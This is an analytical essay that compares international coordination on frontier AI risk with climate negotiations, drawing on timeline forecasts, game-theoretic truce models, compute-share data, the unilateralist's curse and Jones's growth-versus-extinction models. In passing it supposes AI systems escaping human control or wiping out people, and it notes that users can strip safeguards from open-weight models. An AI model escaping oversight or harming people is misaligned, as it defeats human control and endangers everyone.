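The starting dates are debatable. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that CO2 from burning coal could warm the planet. Counting from then, the wait for Kyoto was 101 years. The count for AI could also start much earlier, in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", though the machines he had in mind did not exist.

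Most of the wait came before governments wanted a treaty, and the negotiations themselves could be quick. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly, and it came into force a month later. So governments that were frightened enough could agree on a treaty within a year. But they agreed to that convention after an accident, and it required very little of them, whereas to halt frontier AI they would have to accept much greater demands based on a forecast.

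### Forecasts that keep moving

Some forecasters think the most important developments in AI are much closer than any date in the table. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Such AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but the forecasters fear that companies will use it to build still more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them.

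Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Others read the evidence differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI researcher milestone is somewhat less likely than not to be reached in 2027. OpenAI measured its own progress in a similar way and found only a small speed-up, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than in tests, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

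These forecasts also change often. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. His median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022, then back to the end of 2030 by January 2026, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by January 2026. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident". Within another three months, they had made the large shift to 2027.

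A government that relied on Lifland's median in January 2026 would have thought it had nine years to negotiate. By November it would have faced roughly even odds of having little more than one year. A sceptical minister can also point out that Kokotajlo's date moved more than three years later between 2022 and early 2026. This is much less of a problem for climate negotiators, because their estimates of future warming change slowly compared with the time a treaty takes. Governments that wait for AI forecasts to settle may run out of time to negotiate.

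### Cooperation with fewer rounds

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating, but only if they expect to meet again. Suppose that two rivals play the AI race every year, ignoring the catastrophe, and that a single betrayal ends their truce for good. Each gets 3 a year while the truce holds. A cheat gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every year after that. If p is the chance that another year follows, keeping the truce is better when

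3/(1 − p) > 4 + 2p/(1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. At p = 0.8, keeping the truce is worth 15 and breaking it 12. At p = 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 and breaking it 4.5. A truce can therefore collapse simply because one side expects the race to end soon.

But the length of a round depends on how long a country takes to notice cheating and respond. If rivals could check on each other every month, a race with two years left would have 24 rounds instead of two. Uncertain forecasts may even help. If both sides knew which round was the last, each would plan to cheat in it, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. A country that doesn't know when the race will end has more reason to keep cooperating.

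Short timescales also leave less time to learn. Members of the Montreal Protocol had time to correct a weak first version, but the systems that a first AI treaty was meant to prevent could arrive less than five years after it, which is the length of one round of pledges under the Paris Agreement.

People do not always learn much from repetition. Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes another ten-round climate game for six players, in which some groups also lost money to simulated extreme weather during the game if they had contributed too little. Contributions rose shortly before these events and soon fell back. Groups exposed to the events reached the final target no more often than other groups, according to *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Success depended far more on how many members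 consistently paid too little and relied on the rest to make up the difference. If a decade of damage does little to improve cooperation, losing that decade may matter less than it seems.

A short deadline weakens the role of reputation least, because the United States and China already know a great deal about how the other behaves. If an AI agreement broke down, they could also still retaliate in other ways, such as with tariffs. This only works if cheating does not make the winner too powerful for anyone to punish.

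### Safety in every later century

Surviving the next few years would not end the problem. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Some researchers estimate the risk this century at roughly 20%. If it stayed at that level, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving a thousand years. Halving the risk for this century alone would raise that chance to only 12%, while keeping it at 10% in every century would raise it to 35%.

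In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) concludes that existential risk is also a coordination problem between generations. If humanity wants to keep the average risk per generation to one in a million, a single generation that runs a risk of one in ten uses up the allowance of 100,000 generations, all of which would have to run no risk. Thorstad doubts that this much restraint is easy to secure, because it may be very expensive, each generation bears only a tiny share of the loss from extinction, people are impatient and only moderately altruistic, and nobody can punish their descendants for carelessness. Even full voting in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues might not be reliable enough. If pools kept disappearing at the rate in the simulations, fewer than a third would survive 100 groups.

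The future looks better if the danger is temporary. For example, someone might find a lasting way to keep AI under control, which later generations could inherit and use with little effort. Thorstad doubts that risk will soon drop to a permanently low level, but points out that the argument for giving existential risk overwhelming priority depends heavily on such a drop.

Whether the problem between generations goes away therefore depends on how people achieve safety. Once clean energy is cheaper than coal, later generations have no reason to go back to coal, even if they care nothing about the climate. But knowledge of how to build a dangerous technology may never disappear, unlike CO2, which eventually leaves the atmosphere. A ban on mirror life, for example, would have to hold for as long as people knew how to make it, and would probably become harder to keep as the equipment got cheaper.

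## Is agreement easier when fewer actors are involved?

Agreement is usually easier with fewer actors, and frontier AI currently involves far fewer than climate change. The United States and China together have about four fifths of the world's AI computing power but produce less than half of global carbon dioxide emissions. However, one defector can do far more damage with a dangerous technology than with a coal plant, so even a small group has to be very reliable. The number of actors in frontier AI may also grow soon, and in biology it is already large.

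### Shares of emissions and of computing power

China produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2, the United States 13%, India 8% and the European Union 6%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. These four account for nearly three fifths of the total, but the rest is spread across many countries. Countries that each emit less than 2% of the total, including every EU member, together produced 32.8% in 2024, slightly more than China, according to figures in The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026).

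A country that emits a small share of the world's CO2 can say that its own emissions hardly matter. *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, by the British think tank ECIU, lists 27 countries where articles have mentioned the country's small share. Together, these 27 countries emit about a fifth of the world's CO2.

Press reports often put the American share of AI computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* repeated these figures in September 2026 without a source. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled data on about 500 systems up to early 2025. The data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues thought the split between countries was broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures in this kind of data as lower bounds,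 because China discloses so little.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has a newer estimate based on customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

| | Share of fossil CO2 emissions, 2026 | Share of AI compute added since 2022 |
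|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 72% |
| China | 32% | about 10% |
| Everyone else | 55% | about 18% |

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

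OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the companies that own the chips are not always the ones that build frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI.

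One government could bind all these companies by law, which matters more for coordination than their exact order. If the United States and China each regulated their own developers, international coordination would mostly be a negotiation between those two governments, while controlling emissions would still require agreement among more countries.

### Narrow points in the chip supply chain

An even smaller group of companies makes the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Three companies dominate computer memory: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines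 that print the finest circuits.

A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so a country that lost access to these suppliers could not quickly replace them. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. A few governments could therefore slow almost any newcomer. Fossil fuels have no comparable bottleneck, because dozens of countries produce them and burning them takes no rare equipment.

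But these suppliers have much less control over a country that already has its chips. So far, the United States has also used its position mainly to try to win the race by slowing China down, which gives China little reason to agree to end it.

### Why small groups find it easier

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to provide themselves with public goods, even when every member wants them. In a small group, each member gets a larger share of the benefit. A member will provide a good alone if

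F > C/V

where F is that member's share of the total benefit, C is the cost and V is the total benefit to the group.

In the earlier example of ten countries that share an atmosphere, one country's cuts cost 5 and bring benefits of 10 in total, so C/V is one half. Each country receives a tenth of the benefits, so none of them acts alone. If n of the ten merge into a single country, its cuts cost 5n and bring it n², so it gains by acting alone once n is above 5. If six merged, for example, their cuts would cost 30 and bring them 36.

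Olson's condition depends on who benefits from emissions cuts, not on who has to make them. China produces about a third of emissions but has only about a sixth of the world's people, so it probably gets far less than half of the benefit of a stable climate. The United States likewise probably gets far less than half of the benefit of AI safety. With an existential risk, however, V is so large that even a country with 4% of the world's people might gain by paying the full cost of safety itself, if its own actions reduce the risk.

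Olson expected even small groups to provide too little of a public good, with the largest member contributing more than its share while smaller members relied on it. This reasonably describes what might happen if one country paid for most of the world's AI safety research.

Negotiation also gets harder as more governments take part. Two governments have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and 200 have 19,900. In a group of five, each member can follow what the other four do and can see that its own defection might end the agreement.

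In a climate club, a few large emitters agree on deep cuts and others may join later. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put tariffs on imports from non-members. China, the United States, India and the European Union could negotiate such a deal without the consent of Russia or Saudi Arabia, which they need at the UN talks because decisions there are made by consensus.

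Such a club might be able to agree on more than a group of 200 governments could, but it would cover only 59% of fossil CO2. If its members stopped burning fossil fuels altogether, the rest of the world would still emit about 16 billion tonnes a year, roughly as much as the whole world did in the early 1970s. Factories might also move to countries outside the club, which is one reason for the tariffs. A club of two could cover most frontier AI, so the case for starting small is much stronger for AI than for climate change.

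### When one defector is enough

If each of 200 equal emitters has a 1% chance of breaking its promise in a given year, the world can expect to lose about 1% of the promised cuts. But abstaining from a sufficiently dangerous technology can be a weakest-link good, meaning that one defector may be enough to cause a disaster.

If N actors can each cause such a disaster, and each independently has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects that year is 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

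| Actors able to defect | Chance that someone does within a year | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 18% | 98% |
| 200 | 87% | almost 100% |

For 200 actors to pose the same yearly risk as five, each could have only about a one in 4,000 chance of defecting in a year. Keeping the number of actors small therefore matters much more for these technologies than for the climate. But even among five actors who are each 99% reliable in a given year, at least one will probably defect within 20 years, so a small group must either be extraordinarily reliable or have a way to stop a defector before the damage is done.

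The table also assumes that reliability does not depend on who the actors are. If two rivals each have a 10% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects is 19%, about the same as for 21 actors with a 1% chance each. The small number of leading AI powers is therefore less reassuring when they are the United States and China than it would be if they were Norway and Canada. Defections are also rarely independent in practice, since one country may break an agreement because it suspects another of doing so.

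### The unilateralist's curse

Defectors need not be selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools. Climate policy therefore also has a weakest-link problem, though it arises with this kind of cooling and not with cutting emissions.

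In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V, and each of N actors estimates it with a random error. If V is negative, an actor wrongly thinks the action worthwhile with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One actor then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four actors the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%, even though nobody has become more reckless.

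The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block a decision, as with a veto at the UN Security Council or at a climate conference. The member most pessimistic about a good treaty is the most likely to block it by mistake. A larger group can therefore make a dangerous technology more likely to be released and a treaty to contain it less likely to pass.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgement. They could require a larger expected benefit before acting, and raise that margin as the group grows, or they could hold a majority vote. With five actors and the numbers above, a vote cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its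 safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

AI developers may be less exposed to the curse than the model implies. Their errors are not independent because they read the same research and run similar safety tests, so a fifth developer adds less danger than it would if it judged the risks on its own. But a vote among the five also helps less if they all make the same mistake.

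A more basic objection is that people who ignored the consensus have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues had already answered that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential.

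The historical record is a good argument against demanding conformity in general, but a much weaker one when an action could end humanity, because no number of past successes would make up for one such mistake.

### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

The number of actors able to cause a disaster also affects what kind of agreement could prevent it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if we drew a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts a civilisation as destroyed if at least 15% of the world's people die or global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade, so his definition includes disasters short of extinction. He sorts these technologies by who could do the damage and why.

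| Type and Bostrom's label | Who can do the damage | Why they would | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups | A few people want mass destruction | A deadly pathogen that a small team could make |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors | Each gains by acting, or fears what happens if it doesn't | Nuclear arms races, the AI race |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors | Each gains from something that does slight harm | Greenhouse gas emissions |
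| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Whoever uses the technology | They wrongly believe that it is safe | An AI system that every developer would have approved |

The label for type 2b refers to an imaginary world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to CO2 and warms by 15 or 20°C. Real warming has the same structure but is much less severe. The strangelets in type 0 are particles of exotic matter. In theory, a physics experiment might create them, and they would then convert the whole planet into the same matter.

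Frontier AI currently fits type 2a best. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would show whether it would. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. An agreement between the few governments involved could solve a problem like that. If the governments would all have gone ahead anyway because they misjudged the danger, the case would be type 0, and they would need better research more than a treaty.

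Type 1 is the hardest for diplomats to deal with. A government can offer another government money or threaten it with tariffs, but neither will sway someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five moderately skilled people working for a year can make a germ that kills billions with a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years after that became possible, unless states could reliably stop such groups in advance. A treaty could oblige governments to police their own populations, but it would work only if nearly all of them did so effectively.

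### How long will the group stay small?

The number of companies and governments at the AI frontier may stay small or even shrink, because the cost of leading is rising. According to Pilz and colleagues, the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025 had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion, and the cost of the leading system was nearly doubling every year. If that continued, the leading system in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, which few companies or governments could pay.

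Meanwhile, it gets cheaper to match what the leaders could do a few years earlier. In the same data, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9, so each dollar bought about 30% more computing power every year. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1 million five years later. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

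Dasdan counts low barriers to entry among the reasons that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons. The barriers are not low for the most capable systems at present, but they may be low for any particular dangerous ability a few years after it first appears. The strength of Dasdan's point therefore depends on whether the danger comes only from the most advanced AI of the day or from any system above a fixed level.

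Open-weight models, which their makers publish for anyone to download, shorten the delay further. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders, even though China has a small fraction of American compute. Shares of compute therefore overstate how far ahead the leading companies are. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, and users can often remove its safeguards. Publishing a model is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because one developer can make it available to everyone and nobody can recall it. An agreement limited to today's leaders might hold back a dangerous ability for only a few months unless it also covered the developers close behind them and the models they publish. That delay could still help if the leaders used it to prepare defences.

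Biology already has far more actors. Researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 51 working laboratories of the highest safety level in 2023, but scientists can also alter microbes in many thousands of ordinary laboratories. No laboratory can make mirror life yet, and for now only a few well-equipped groups could try. The problem therefore concerns only a few research funders today, but as the tools improve, it could concern every government with a biotechnology industry.

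Governments may be able to reduce the number of actors again by creating a chokepoint. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. These companies would hold a position in biology something like TSMC's in AI chips, but governments would have to create this arrangement on purpose and maintain it as the machines became cheaper.

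## Who gains and who pays?

Even a small group of countries can fail to agree if some of them would lose from an agreement. Climate policy has many losers, from oil exporters to coal miners, and governments have argued for more than thirty years about who should compensate whom. Everyone would lose from extinction, but some other dangers of advanced technology would leave winners. Restraint would also require large sacrifices, but mostly of benefits that people don't have yet, so it should be easier to accept now than later.

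### Who pays for emissions cuts?

When a government closes a coal plant, the plant's owners and workers bear the cost almost immediately. The benefit is slightly less warming for the whole world, mostly in later decades and centuries.

The countries that suffer most from warming have usually done little to cause it. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but produces only about 4% of fossil CO2. Many Africans depend on rain-fed crops, and their governments can't afford much protection against droughts and floods. At COP31, according to allAfrica's *Climate Finance Falls Short As Calls Grow for Polluters to Pay*, a Nigerian activist asked why a country that had emitted so little paid far more than richer ones to borrow money to cope with the effects of warming. Such countries badly want an agreement, but they have few emissions to cut in exchange.

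Fossil fuel exporters lose if climate policy succeeds. Saudi Arabia exported about six million barrels of crude oil a day in 2024, which at $80 a barrel would bring in about $175 billion a year. Most of that income would disappear if the world stopped burning oil, and nobody has offered to replace it. At COP31 in Antalya, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision on cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

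### The dispute over climate finance

Rich countries accepted in 1992 that they should help poorer ones pay for climate policy. In 2009 they promised $100 billion a year by 2020, and reached that figure two years late. They now aim to lead efforts to raise at least $300 billion a year by 2035, as part of a wider goal of $1.3 trillion a year that includes private investment. On current trends, the world could miss the wider goal by $840 billion a year, according to an assessment reported by allAfrica.

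Many developing countries regard climate finance as a debt for past emissions and want more of it as public grants. Rich countries would rather rely on loans and private investment. They also want contributions from China and the Gulf states, which the 1992 climate convention treats as developing countries. At COP31, developing countries sought a two-year programme focused on rich countries' obligations. They got a finance programme, but the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, considered the result largely procedural.

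Donors have more reason to pay for emissions cuts than for adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of warming. A solar farm in Kenya reduces warming for the donor too, but a sea wall in Bangladesh mainly protects Bangladesh. Unsurprisingly, adaptation gets much less money. At COP30 in 2025, countries agreed to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but at COP31 in Antalya they couldn't agree on the starting figure. Tripling the roughly $26 billion that developing countries received in 2023 would give $78 billion, while tripling the $40 billion promised for 2025 would give $120 billion. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the African Group criticised the draft pact for leaving this open. Guterres said that even tripling the money would meet less than 30% of the need.

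The UN's own funds are small. Countries pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund at COP31, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. Another fund helps developing countries deal with damage they could not prevent. It had received 176 requests from 119 countries totaling about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

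### Winners and losers at home

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, think the main conflict over climate policy takes place within countries, between people who would gain from it and people who would lose. The usual explanation for weak climate policy is free riding between countries, but when they reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, they found the evidence for it weak compared with its influence.

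Suppose closing a country's coal mines would cost 50,000 miners $40,000 each and benefit 50 million other people by $100 each. The country would gain $3 billion overall, even if no other country acted. But the miners would fight the plan hard, while few of the others would change their vote over $100. The mines' owners would fight it too, and they have more money. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes how fossil fuel producers either pass the costs of climate policy on to consumers or lobby to prevent it. An international treaty does not remove this opposition, but compensation might, since the 50 million winners could repay the miners in full for $40 each. Germany tried something similar when it promised its coal regions up to €40 billion.

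Researchers disagree about whether this disproves the free-riding explanation. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that free riding implies that countries respond to one another's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement, and that neither happens. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) criticised their argument in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, and Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) defended it in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The evidence is hard to interpret because, in the ten-country model, a country's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so countries have no reason to respond to one another's policies. A country that makes some cuts for cleaner air may also still do less than would be best for all ten. Melnick challenges another standard prediction, that countries do less when others do more, in a working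 paper.

Domestic conflict explains some events better than free riding does. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again, its incentive to free ride hardly changed, but the party in power did. Free riding better explains why even governments keen on climate policy do much less than would be best for the world.

### Does everyone lose from a catastrophe?

People who call for cooperation on AI often say that a catastrophe would hurt everybody. This is true of extinction, which would leave no country better off. In Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones says that somebody could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or that an AI system could wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice.

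Misuse that doesn't cause extinction affects countries unequally, because attackers choose their targets and rich countries can usually afford better vaccines and computer security. Some governments also carry out cyberattacks, so a ban would deprive them of a weapon as well as protect them from it.

If one country used AI to dominate the others, that country's government would presumably welcome this. Its allies might prefer it to domination by a rival.

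| Harm | Who loses | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Nobody |
| Misuse short of extinction | Mainly the targets and countries with weak defences | The attackers, including some governments |
| Domination by the leading country | Its rivals, and possibly its own citizens | Its government, and perhaps its allies |

The claim that everyone loses holds only for extinction. A government can want to prevent extinction and still oppose a limit on frontier AI, because the limit would also take away its chance of dominating others. Countries with no chance of leading in AI have much less to lose from a limit, but like low-lying island states in the climate talks, they can do little about the danger by holding back.

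### What would restraint cost?

Making AI safer looks cheap in purely financial terms. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog post, points out that ending emissions means spending many trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the world's economy, and calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial in comparison. It also notes that red tape now mostly hinders climate policy by delaying green projects, whereas slowing AI down can make it safer.

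But the main drawback of restraint is that people would have to do without the technology's benefits. Powerful AI might speed up economic growth and the search for new medicines, and poor people have the most to gain from both. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day.

Companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres because they expect AI to keep improving. A rule against training more powerful systems would hurt their shareholders and lenders. But the data centres could still run existing systems, whereas a coal plant is worth much less once its owner is banned from burning coal.

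Governments that stopped developing the technology would give up a possible military advantage. If the major powers all stopped at once, none would fall further behind, but they would still disagree about where to stop. A freeze at today's level would preserve the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling would let others catch up. Climate negotiators face a similar problem, because equal percentage cuts in emissions would let rich countries keep emitting more per person than poor ones.

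The domestic politics of restraint may be easier for AI than for climate change. Climate policy threatens jobs and cheap petrol that voters already have. AI restraint would mostly deprive them of things they have never had, such as a cure for a disease, and people usually object more strongly to losing something than to not getting it. Restraint would also let some workers keep jobs that AI might otherwise take. The most obvious losers would be AI companies, chipmakers and their investors. Many people in the AI industry acknowledge the danger, as the 2023 blog post notes, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the history of climate policy. But more people will have something to lose from restraint as they come to depend on AI.

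### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the benefits of faster growth against the risk of extinction. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but also brings a chance δ of extinction in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

v(c) < g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10. Society should therefore keep going until people are rich enough for v to reach 10, and then stop.

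How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they are. On this assumption, v equals 6 + log c, with today's American consumption set at 1. For v to reach 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold (log c = 4), which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so society should accept a one in three chance of extinction.

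The result is very different if each doubling of consumption adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. In that case v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so society should use the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk δ is 2%, then g/δ is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

Jones finds the more cautious assumption more convincing, partly because the other can justify almost any risk if the economic gains are large enough. In a second version of his model, where the whole risk comes at once, the cautious assumption implies that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. The prospect of better medicine is a much stronger argument against restraint than the prospect of faster growth, because if AI also halved death rates, so that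 people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise to 29%.

The argument is weaker against a short delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could halve the death rate, waiting a year would mean about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Jones also notes that in his model, a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse should accept less risk than is optimal in the model.

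People in poorer countries may reasonably want to take more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Under the cautious assumption and with a risk of 2% a year, an average American, with v at 6, would not want to use the AI. Someone with half as much consumption has v at 2.5 and would want to use it for more than five years, at a total risk of 10%. So people can disagree about the right amount of restraint even if they agree on the odds of extinction and would all die from it. But this assumes that the poorer person's consumption would grow as fast as the American's. If it grew by only 4% a year, g/δ would be 2, and the poorer person would not want to use the AI either.

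In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones later estimated what society should spend on reducing the risk if it develops AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. His central estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, without giving any weight to future generations. The estimate depends on a guess about how much risk the money could remove, but spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. For the United States alone, 1% would be about $300 billion a year, as much as the climate finance goal for all developing countries.

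### Could safety become as cheap as solar power?

Cheap clean energy means climate policy now requires much less sacrifice, and safety research might do the same for AI policy. The 2023 blog post, however, expresses doubt that safe AI will ever be economically better than unsafe AI. A solar farm can replace a coal plant because it sells the same electricity for less. Many AI safety measures are more like equipment that captures carbon from a coal plant's chimney, which adds cost without giving customers anything extra.

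Some safety research pays for itself, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions. Safety researchers also helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much more useful. But customers cannot tell a system that will never escape human control from one with a one in a thousand chance of doing so. More generally, Leigh argues in an Australian Treasury lecture that developers profit from greater capability, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to rivals and future generations. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on safeguards.

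Developers may also have to keep replacing their safety methods. A solar farm that is cheaper than coal today will probably still be cheaper in ten years, but a method that controls today's AI may fail on a more capable system. Even a perfect, free method would remove only some of the danger. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to wipe people out on its own, but it is more useful to an owner who wants to attack or dominate others.

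Cheaper safety methods would still make regulation easier. Governments could not have required a switch to electric cars and heat pumps with 1970s technology, because voters would not have accepted the cost. Similarly, governments will find it easier to require safety measures that barely affect an AI system's price or performance.

### Paying countries to hold back

Countries that would lose from an agreement may still join if others pay them. For AI, researchers call this benefit sharing. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things that could be shared: resources, access to AI systems, and profits.

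There is also a moral argument for sharing, separate from payment for restraint. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their examples is the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations while women and babies died in difficult births. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) adds that AI depends on workers, data, public research and natural resources in many countries, so an AI company's home country may not be the only one with a claim on its profits. It suggests royalties or an international fund as possible ways to share them.

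Demands for climate finance rest largely on blame for past emissions, and rich countries have been reluctant to accept that blame. In 2015 they insisted that the Paris Agreement's article on climate damage should not create any liability. Countries that lead in AI could share their gains without admitting fault.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes benefit sharing as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier. Under one proposal, members would also restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet the treaty's standards, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs.

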